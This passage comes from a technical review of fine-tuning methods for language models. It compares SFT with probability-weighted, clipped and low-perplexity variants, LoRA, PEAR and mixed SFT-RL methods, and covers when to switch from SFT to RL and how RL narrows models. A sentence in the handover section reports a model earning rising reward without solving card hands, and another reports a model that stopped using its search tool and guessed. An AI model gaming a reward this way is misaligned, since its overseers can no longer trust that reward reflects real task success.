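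where sg means that training treats the factor as a constant. Since p∇log p equals ∇p, DFT raises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT raises the sum of their logarithms. The model computes a score for each possible token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the two methods push the correct token's score up by different amounts.

| Probability of the correct token | Push from SFT, 1 − p | Push from DFT, p(1 − p) |
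|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

SFT makes its largest updates on tokens the model gives low probability, while DFT barely updates on those tokens and mainly affects tokens with intermediate probability.

The derivation doesn't quite support Wu and colleagues' claim that the factor of one over the probability is a flaw that makes SFT's updates excessively large. An answer that the model would sample once in 1,000 tries gets a weight of 1,000, so the rarity and the weight cancel, and the gradient on a token's score never exceeds 1 in size. The derivation does show that SFT trains on every demonstration at full strength, however unlikely the model is to produce it, while RL reinforces an answer only as often as the model produces it. DFT brings that property of RL into SFT.

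DFT also shares RL's difficulty with answers that the model would almost never give. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

In mathematics, DFT did much better than SFT. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, and all five had a higher average with DFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. This comparison may understate how well SFT can do. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for four of the five models, and training on NuminaMath made Ren and colleagues' model worse even at mathematics. Ignoring unlikely tokens should help most when the demonstrations are poor. The models were also trained and tested on mathematics, so the results provide little evidence about retention.

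Lin and colleagues tested retention with a similar method, TALR, which weights each token by its probability raised to the power 1/τ. This equals DFT's weight when τ = 1. Unlike DFT, TALR resets τ during training according to the typical loss in the current batch, and it sets a minimum weight. The table gives scores on medical calculations and on general tests, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
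|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |
| SFT with a penalty on weight changes | 50.6 / 69.7 | 55.5 / 39.5 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR retained 12 more points of general ability than ordinary SFT and scored less than 2 points lower on the new task. At the lower rate, it retained only about 3 more points of general ability and scored 2.5 points lower on the new task. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate did much better overall than TALR at the higher rate, so TALR's reweighting was useful alongside a low learning rate but was a poor substitute for it.

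### Clipping large changes

Instead of weighting tokens by their probability, a developer can limit how much any token's probability may change. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow this from the RL algorithm PPO. Their method, PSFT, compares each demonstration token's current probability with its probability in a recent copy of the model:

$$r_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

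Once r_t exceeds 1 + ε, the token stops contributing to the update. With ε at 0.28, a token whose probability starts at 0.01 can rise only to 0.0128 before the copy must be updated for it to rise further. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit, since even a probability of 1 would make the ratio only 1.11. Like DFT, clipping therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens, but it slows their progress instead of nearly stopping it, because the copy is updated throughout training.

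Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long mathematics solutions. "Other subjects" is an average of seven tests, one of which is instruction following.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Other subjects | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| PSFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
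| PSFT after a period of SFT | 48.2 | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| PSFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |
| PSFT after a period of SFT | 38.4 | 53.5 | 33.1 |

PSFT scored about a point lower than SFT in mathematics but kept nearly all of Qwen's instruction-following ability and most of Llama's. The instruction-following test alone accounts for more than half of PSFT's advantage over SFT outside mathematics. Models trained with a preliminary period of SFT before PSFT had the best mathematics scores, but they followed instructions as poorly as models trained with SFT alone, so the damage probably happened in that first period and PSFT didn't repair it.

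The KL penalty, by contrast, barely improved retention. These comparisons don't show whether SFT at a lower learning rate would have retained as much as PSFT. That is a serious gap, since a low rate also prevents large changes and takes no extra work to implement.

### Training only on likely tokens

The simplest way to deal with hard tokens is to leave them out of the loss. Low-perplexity training does this by counting only tokens whose perplexity is below some threshold, while the whole demonstration stays in the model's input. A token's perplexity is one over the probability the model gives it, so a token with probability 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25 and one with probability 0.01 has a perplexity of 100.

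A model trained this way can still learn something new. When Lin and colleagues let only tokens with a probability above 0.2 (a perplexity below 5) contribute to the updates, the share of tokens above the threshold grew from the first epoch to the second. As the model learned the easier parts of the medical solutions, some of the harder parts became likely enough to train on.

Lin and colleagues found that most tokens in those solutions were easy from the start, with a median probability close to 1 in all six models they examined, even though the models did poorly on the task. The few hard tokens often carried the medical knowledge, such as the factor for converting a dose of one opioid into its morphine equivalent. Others were hard only because the solution was worded differently from how the model would have written it. A probability threshold can't separate the two kinds, so it removes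 the medical knowledge along with the unfamiliar wording.

Researchers disagree about which tokens to favour. Yu and colleagues' survey describes one method that trains only on high-probability tokens and another that keeps those with the highest loss. This is partly because the methods have different aims. Those meant to protect old abilities will favour easy tokens, while those meant to teach new material will favour hard ones.

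*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the weights in these methods can make an update larger or smaller but can't reverse a harmful one. Its alternative first trains an add-on to the model by ordinary SFT, then freezes it and learns how strongly to apply it at each token. A strength of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the full effect of SFT, and a negative value pushes the model in the opposite direction from SFT. This beat both SFT and token reweighting on three Qwen models, though it adds a second stage of training.

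### Low-rank adapters

That add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 correction needs two 4,096-by-16 matrices, or about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% as many. Developers use LoRA mainly to save memory, but the restriction might also limit forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

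Lin and colleagues' very poor results for LoRA are weak evidence against the method. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, LoRA averaged 26.6% on medical calculations, compared with 55.8% for SFT, but that rate is probably far too low for an adapter. *GAIN* (2026) treats 3 × 10⁻⁴, sixty times higher, as a cautious rate for LoRA. Gemma3-4B also scored exactly 12.41% on the general tests after LoRA at both learning rates, which suggests that something other than forgetting went wrong.

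*GAIN* tests LoRA over a longer sequence, training a model on text from eight domains one after another. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, training on a single domain caused almost no forgetting, but after all eight, perplexity on the earlier domains had risen by 10.2% on average. The paper concludes that LoRA's forgetting over a sequence is structural and that tuning the learning rate can't solve it. Testing one rate isn't enough to prove that, but the result does show that a setting that causes little forgetting in one stage may cause more over many. The longest SFT sequence that Joshi and colleagues tried had three tasks, and their model learned all three without severe forgetting.

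### Comparisons with a low learning rate

A new training method has to beat SFT at both the usual learning rate and a low one. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) compares several of the methods above with both baselines by training Qwen3-4B to answer in Galician. The first column of results shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, adjusted for ties, and the second shows the average change on four general tests.

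| Method | Wins in Galician | Change in general abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| SFT | 89.0% | −14.3 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 77.5% | −0.7 |
| DFT | 80.0% | +2.4 |
| TALR | 77.5% | −0.9 |
| Low-perplexity tokens only | 81.5% | −1.0 |
| LoRA | 90.5% | −13.4 |

DFT is the only method here that beats low-rate SFT on both gain and retention, though its lead in Galician is small. Low-perplexity training gains 4 points more than low-rate SFT with about the same retention. TALR is no better than low-rate SFT, and with a second model it was worse on both measures. LoRA has almost the same results as ordinary SFT, so restricting the form of the update didn't improve retention by itself.

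Lowering the learning rate reduced performance in Galician by 11.5 points, compared with a single point on ToolUse. With the second model, the drop was only 3 points. A learning rate between the two might have given a better balance, and a full search like Joshi and colleagues' would have found it. This comparison doesn't include PSFT, so its results have yet to be tested in the same way.

New work continues to report large losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. In one test, which combined mathematics problems with rules about the format of the answer, SFT raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the format. Joshi and colleagues typically saw losses as large as these at high learning rates, and in several of their experiments a lower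 rate and a smaller batch removed most of the loss.

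## When to stop SFT and start RL

Developers often follow SFT with RL, and then only the model's performance after both stages matters. The SFT checkpoint with the highest score isn't always the best one to start RL from. With too little SFT, the model gives too few correct answers for RL to reinforce, and with too much, its answers vary so little that RL has few alternatives to reinforce. The right amount depends on the model and the task, and sometimes it is best to skip SFT entirely.

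### What SFT supplies

GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from a problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of being mixed. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is over 99%, and at 99% it falls back to about 8%. A little SFT can get the model to sometimes solve problems it almost never solved before, and training can then switch to RL.

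Much of the early benefit of SFT comes from learning the output format. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B on the card game GeneralPoints and saved checkpoints throughout. At checkpoint 10, 80% of Llama's attempts had an illegal format, but by checkpoint 50 fewer than 0.1% did. When they skipped SFT, RL hardly converged, because almost every answer earned a low score. In some runs that started with little or no SFT, the reward rose while the success rate stayed low, so the model was earning reward without solving the hands.

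RL without SFT can fail in a similar way on tasks that require tools. When *Internalizing the Future* (2026) applied GRPO without SFT to a search task that required looking up several facts in turn, the model eventually stopped calling the search tool and guessed the answer. In *ACLArena* (2026), RL without SFT on search tasks also lowered the share of answers in a valid format, and more answers reached the length limit.

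### What too much SFT removes

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained EvoLM-4B on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs, then ran the same RL on each checkpoint. In the table, pass@1 and pass@K are scores on MATH-500 before RL, and the last column is an average over five mathematics tests.

| SFT | Training loss | Pass@1 | Pass@K | Mathematics after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
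| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 15.2 | 30.5 | 20.0 |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 15.8 | 27.0 | 17.5 |

The longer run produced a slightly better model before RL and a worse one afterwards. It also reduced the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities from 0.184 to 0.024. For a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.184 corresponds to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. An entropy of 0.024 corresponds to about 99.6% and 0.4%, so the model would rarely sample the less likely token. During RL, the over-trained model had larger gradients, but its weights moved less and its reward improved less.

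Few developers would train for 32 epochs. The result was also less clear in a second experiment, where Qwen3-8B learned to handle customer requests. After RL, the over-trained model scored lower than the moderately trained one on retail requests (70.3 vs. 78.3) but higher on airline requests (19.9 vs. 16.1).

Liu and colleagues also found a way to repair the mathematics model. They averaged its weights equally with the base model's, then reset the few neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. Together, these steps lowered the mathematics average from 11.8 to 8.1 before RL but raised it from 17.5 to 19.7 after RL. Averaging alone reached 19.3 after RL, so most developers could skip the more complicated neuron reset.

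After RL, the repaired model also did best on general multiple-choice tests, averaging 15.3, compared with 14.1 for the moderately trained model and 12.2 for the over-trained one. However, these scores are no better than guessing, so they mostly reflect how often the models produced a usable answer.

### An early peak on the changed task

Jin and colleagues tested their checkpoints under the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used, where face cards no longer all count as 10. Llama's accuracy peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen's peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800. Accuracy under the new rule then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Loss on unseen hands under the training rule also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the decline. Out-of-distribution accuracy also peaked early and then fell in the navigation task and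 in a task that trained the models to compute matrix rank and tested them on determinants.

Even the loss under the new rule was a poor guide to accuracy. It began to rise at about checkpoint 50, but accuracy kept improving until checkpoint 140. Llama became more likely to treat a king as 10, which raised the loss, but its arithmetic also improved, so it was more likely to find a solution when it did treat the king as 13.

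Jin and colleagues then started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. With Llama, RL improved accuracy under the new rule only if it started between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model could solve roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Even then, accuracy under the new rule never exceeded SFT's own peak. They conclude that RL restores an ability that SFT has damaged but doesn't create a better one. On this account, RL did well in Chu and colleagues' experiment partly because the SFT it was compared with had continued far past its peak.

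The claim that RL cannot pass the peak is less certain than the decline. The test has 234 hands, and Llama solved 40 of them at checkpoint 100, 41 at checkpoint 140 and 35 at checkpoint 150, so the exact position of the peak is partly due to chance. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes SFT's best result look better than it is.

Stopping SFT at the peak wouldn't have been a good solution. At checkpoint 140, Llama solved fewer than about 40% of hands under the training rule, and RL from that point didn't help under the new rule. To do well under both rules, a developer would have had to continue SFT past the peak and then use RL to recover some of the lost performance.

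The content of the SFT data may matter as much as when SFT stops. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes synthetic tasks in which RL generalized well after SFT on individual skills but poorly after SFT on complete solutions.

### Why RL needs a middling success rate

Jin and colleagues attribute the limits of the useful range to the advantages that RL learns from. In PPO, the algorithm they use, an answer's advantage is its reward minus a learned estimate of the expected reward. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the estimate is accurate. If the model succeeds half the time, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If it succeeds 95% of the time, most advantages are +0.05 and a few are −0.95. Each update then depends heavily on how many of the rare failures are in the batch, which makes training unstable. Training is unstable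 for the same reason when the success rate is very low and successes are rare.

At the checkpoints where RL worked, the advantages were spread out fairly evenly. Their distribution had an entropy above 2.55 and a KL divergence below 0.16 from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. These thresholds come from the same runs they are meant to explain, so they aren't reliable targets for other developers.

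The average success rate can also be misleading. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest averages 50%, but it would learn nothing from GRPO on those problems. The share of prompts that get both correct and wrong answers is a more direct measure of whether the model can learn from GRPO.

Many hands also have several solutions. RL rewards all of them, while SFT favours the one in the dataset. This difference may help explain how RL recovers some of what SFT lost.

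### Rotation in the weights

Jin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the decline in the model's weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to inputs in the direction v_i and produces an output in the direction u_i, with strength σ_i. Training could change the directions, which are the singular vectors, or the strengths, which are the singular values.

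The strengths hardly changed during SFT or RL, and restoring their earlier values had almost no effect on accuracy, while restoring the earlier directions had a large effect. Jin and colleagues conclude that forgetting and recovery depend on rotation. But a large effect from the full swap was almost certain, because when the strengths have barely changed, restoring all the old directions gives back almost exactly the old matrix, and so the old model's behavior.

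In partial swaps on Llama, restoring the 768 strongest of 4,096 directions recovered accuracy under the new rule, while accuracy under the training rule fell substantially only when about 2,560 were restored. Some of the damage may therefore be separable from the new skill. Qwen changed much less in these tests. In another experiment, penalizing rotation of the 512 strongest directions during SFT gave higher accuracy under the new rule than ordinary SFT at nearly every checkpoint, with about the same accuracy under the training rule.

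However, the amount of rotation doesn't explain recovery. In the one matrix Jin and colleagues examined closely, the directions were about as far from the base model's after RL as before it. They leave open what RL does differently.

### Predicting the score after RL

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's score after SFT predicts its score after RL. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12B parameters on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

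Repeating the same examples during SFT sometimes raised the SFT score without improving the score after RL. Eight epochs of SFT gave a better score than two before RL, but a worse one after it. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, the SFT score kept rising for four epochs, while the post-RL score levelled off after two. But for the same amount of SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

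SFT results were also misleading when the training examples were short. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than those trained on a random selection, but scored lower after RL. Short solutions are closer to what the model would already write, so they are easier to imitate, and the model probably learns less from them.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when the model begins to memorize repeated data. The other is pass@k for a large k, such as 64. If a model produces n answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

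$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 attempts adds only 0.016 to the sum for pass@1, but 0.69 to the sum for pass@64. Pass@64 therefore gives a rough idea of how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, which are the ones where RL has something to reinforce.

The next table shows how well each measure ranked the models by their final scores, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

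| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples they used | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples they used | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can be compared only between runs on the same kind of data, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. It also wouldn't have revealed the problem in the card game, where it kept falling as accuracy under the new rule declined. It can detect memorization of training examples, but not overfitting to one rule.

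The results from Liu and colleagues support the case for pass@k. The 32-epoch model had the higher pass@1 before RL, but the 2-epoch model had the higher pass@k and the better final score. However, pass@k is less reliable for comparing different SFT methods. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with many versions of the SFT loss, and the models' pass@k ranking didn't always match their ranking after RL.

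### Weighting SFT data for later RL

One of those versions trained only on tokens the model already considered likely, the same low-perplexity approach that protected earlier abilities in the Galician experiment. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it gave the best puzzle score after SFT but the worst after RL. A method that helps a model retain earlier abilities can therefore prepare it poorly for RL.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different weighting, called PEAR. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, so a demonstration is of little use if it continues in a way that the model would almost never follow. PEAR gives each token a weight that depends on the rest of the demonstration:

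$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Here T is the length of the demonstration, π_data is the model that wrote it, and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose two tokens remain, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under π_data and 0.3 and 0.4 under the model in training. Ignoring γ, the current token's weight is 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17. DFT would use only the current token's own probability.

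A long product of ratios can easily become enormous or shrink to almost zero, so PEAR limits each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. One unlikely token then reduces the weight of earlier tokens by at most 8%, but thirty in a row reduce it by about 90%.

In the next experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on one collection of logic puzzles and RL on another. They measured the scores after RL.

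| Base model | RL alone | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

PEAR also helped in mathematics, where it raised the average after RL from 39% to 43% for the 4B model and from 35% to 41% for the 8B model, and it did better than DFT and PSFT. The main weakness of these comparisons is that SFT used a fixed learning rate for each kind of task, and the rate for puzzles, 3 × 10⁻⁵, was fairly high. A lower rate also keeps the model closer to its own way of answering, so it might have achieved some of the same benefit.

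PEAR requires each token's probability under the model that wrote the demonstrations, which a developer can't calculate if that model is closed. Substituting an open model still worked much better than ordinary SFT. As Yu and colleagues note in their survey, other methods prepare for RL by preserving the relative probabilities of alternative tokens, and these don't need the source model.

### Mixing SFT and RL

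Another way to avoid choosing a handover point is to use both kinds of training at once. Researchers have proposed several such mixed-policy methods:

- LUFFY adds expert solutions to the model's own rollouts during GRPO.
- ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT, using SFT for problems that the model fails to solve.
- SRFT combines an SFT loss and an RL loss in every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it finish.
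- HPT uses SFT on a problem if every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that the papers introducing mixed-policy methods relied on weak SFT runs in the comparisons where they reported better results than SFT followed by RL.

Two software bugs caused much of the problem. Training software often splits a batch into smaller pieces that fit in memory and adds up their gradients before updating the model. In one configuration of DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer, so the rest of the batch had no effect on the update. The second bug averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If one piece had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each token in the first counted nine times as much as a token in the second.

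SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 on six tests with both bugs present. Fixing only the first bug raised the average to 53.4, fixing only the second raised it to 49.1, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The mixed-policy methods ran in different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug weakened only the SFT runs they were compared with.

SRFT's comparison was weak for a different reason: its SFT learning rate was ten times lower than in the other papers. SFT averaged 48.3 across six tests with SRFT's settings, which also included a larger batch, and 53.8 with the settings Limozin and colleagues used. The low learning rate left the model undertrained, although low rates often improve retention.

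The next table compares the corrected pipeline's scores with those the other papers reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "Other subjects" is the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL for 50 steps | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then RL for 500 steps | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT | – | 59.5 |
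| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |

SFT followed by RL has the best score in mathematics, and only SRFT beats it on other subjects. Most of SRFT's 2.6-point lead comes from one test, GPQA, and Limozin and colleagues didn't try to reproduce SRFT's results. When they reran ReLIFT, its average on other subjects was 3.3 points below the published figure, so a lead of this size could be due to differences in setup. SRFT may still generalize better, so it would be worth testing.

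GPQA also accounts for about 70% of RL's improvement on other subjects. The model's GPQA score rose from 24.6% after SFT to 40.6% after RL. The score after SFT was close to the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options.

The difference was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. After SFT, the model started RL with about 60% of the possible reward. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the reward started near zero and never passed 30%, because the model was learning from its own answers while almost all of them were still wrong.

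These results don't rule out mixed training in general. None of these papers applied a mixed method to a model that had already been through SFT that worked properly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tried another mixed method, in which each step makes separate SFT and RL updates from the same weights and averages them. Among methods that used one demonstration per problem, this method had the highest pass@32 at every pretraining checkpoint tested, ahead of SFT followed by RL.

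### When SFT is unnecessary

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found a case where SFT did lasting harm. They trained models to answer questions about their own behavior, such as how likely a change to a prompt is to change their answer. They determined the correct answer by running the model several times on the original and changed prompts and comparing the results.

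With Llama-3.1-8B, RL alone worked best, SFT followed by RL came second, and SFT alone came last, below the model with no further training. The order was the same for a second model. SFT failed on kinds of questions absent from its training data, and later RL didn't restore the lost performance. The model could probably already understand the questions and answer in the right format, so SFT had little to add. RL could also teach the format directly, because Zeng and colleagues gave a bonus for every correctly formatted answer.

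Kang and colleagues also saw no benefit from SFT with Qwen3-4B-Base in mathematics. More SFT examples improved the model's score before RL but not after, and repeating the examples lowered the final score. Huan and colleagues' run on Qwen3-14B-Base likewise shows that RL can work well in mathematics without SFT. But Qwen3 models did far better on logic puzzles when SFT came first. Whether a base model is strong enough to skip SFT therefore depends on the task.

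Skipping SFT can also protect other abilities. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL directly from the base model changed the model's general abilities least, while SFT usually lowered them. This is a good reason to choose RL alone if both routes reach a similar score on the new task. Limozin and colleagues didn't compare against RL alone, so their results don't show whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed SFT.

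### Choosing the handover checkpoint

The following procedure combines the checks that worked best in these experiments. No one has tested it as a whole.

1. Sample at least 64 answers from the base model to each of a few hundred RL prompts. Count how many answers have a valid format, and how many prompts would give a mixture of right and wrong answers in a group of eight. If both shares are high, include the base model as a candidate for RL.
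2. Run SFT and save checkpoints often, especially early on. In the card game, the model had learned the format within the first 5% of the run, and accuracy under the new rule peaked within the first 15%.
3. Test each checkpoint on the trained task, on a version with changed rules, and on earlier abilities. Measure the loss on held-out examples too. Drop any checkpoint that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another.
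4. Repeat the first step's sampling for the remaining checkpoints and drop those with few mixed prompts. An average success rate of 40% to 80% is a rough guide, though it comes from a single game.
5. Rank the rest by pass@64. If two are close, prefer the one that does better on the changed task and earlier abilities.
6. Run RL from the best two or three, and from the base model if it qualified. Choose between them using the same tests after RL.

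The last step takes the longest, with each of Kang and colleagues' RL runs lasting up to five days. Stopping the weaker candidates early would save time. In the experiment by Limozin and colleagues, 50 steps at a higher learning rate achieved about 70% of the improvement in mathematics that 500 steps did. But Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest, so a short run is safer for ruling out a candidate that fails to learn than for choosing between two that are both improving.

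If the only available checkpoint has had too much SFT, averaging its weights with the base model's is worth trying first because it takes little compute. The averaged model may score worse until RL is complete, so a low score before RL isn't a good reason to reject it.

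## How the RL stage can narrow a model

RL usually changes a model less than SFT does, partly because the model learns from its own answers, but it can still make the model narrower. RL on one subject can lower accuracy in others or make the model depend on the wording of its training prompts, and RL on several tasks in a row can make it forget the earlier ones. A model can also stop finding solutions it used to find only occasionally, even while its average accuracy rises.

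### Transfer between subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 published RL-trained models with their starting models on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Training on mathematics or programming also improved results in the other. Models trained on either or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but their average on the knowledge-heavy tests barely changed (−0.27 points).

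Results varied widely around these averages. Outside the training subjects, they ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and eight of the 18 models did worse even in the subjects they had trained on. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison, training one 1.5B model with GRPO on 40,000 problems from a single subject at a time. Training on mathematics raised its mathematics score by 3.1 points and lowered its average in other subjects by 1.8. The same training raised a 3B Llama model's mathematics score by 6.5 points and its average in other subjects by 1.4, so transfer can be weak without lowering scores in other subjects.

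Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects at a time. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even after training on other subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do improved mainly after training on examples of the same kind. They argue that pretraining had already covered the first three subjects well, so RL on almost anything could bring out abilities the model already had. They didn't measure pretraining exposure directly, and difficulty may also matter, since scores on the easier tests within a subject rose more after training on other subjects.

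Mathematics and programming seem to benefit from training on other subjects more than they help those subjects. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared the directions of training updates from different subjects and found that those from mathematics and programming worked slightly against almost all the others. But the strongest conflict was between mathematics and programming, which helped each other in Hu and colleagues' tests, so update directions don't reliably predict final scores.

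RL on a very small dataset can also cause large drops in performance on other tests. Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Warm Up Before You Train*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B on 50 programming problems. Its programming score rose by 24.3 points, but its score on MATH fell by 13.8. RL on 100 history questions raised its history score by 14.8 points and lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, the broad test that the questions came from, by 8.5.

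RL on a narrow task can also improve performance on other tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that using RL to train models to find counterexamples improved their results on four standard reasoning tests, with every model given the same prompt.

### Why the results differ

The effect of RL on tasks outside the training domain depends heavily on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests their scores moved in opposite directions. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so Qwen could probably gain on some of these tests just by learning to finish its answers properly.

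Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a language model first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. RL on mathematics makes the strategies that work in mathematics more common, and this preference carries over to other prompts that the language model represents in a similar way. The more similar two subjects are in this sense, the more training on one affects the other. Accuracy on the other subject rises if the preferred strategies work there and falls if they don't.

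The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either mathematics problems across the full range of difficulty or a selection of mostly harder ones.

| Test | All problems | Mostly harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Easier mathematics (MATH500) | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Easier programming (HumanEval) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
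| Harder programming (LiveCodeBench) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Simpler table questions (HiTab) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Harder table questions (MultiHiertt) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Training on harder problems raised mathematics scores but lowered scores on the easier tests in other subjects. The programming score collapsed after about 100 training steps, which the mathematics scores alone would not have shown.

RL also changes the length and format of answers. After Shrestha and colleagues trained a model on history questions, it gave very short answers, which suited recall questions but probably hurt it on problems that need several steps. As a remedy, they ran SFT before RL, using long reasoning about Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Models with this warm-up did better in other subjects than models without it, but gained less in history (10.8 points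 instead of 14.8). The long reasoning was essential, because SFT on short solutions to the same puzzles cut the MATH score from 44% to 11%.

An RL model sometimes scores poorly because of the test prompt. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that one published RL model scored only 38.7% on following instructions. They attribute this to the model having been trained with a different chat template from the one used in the test. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message and the model's answer begin.

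### Sensitivity to prompt wording

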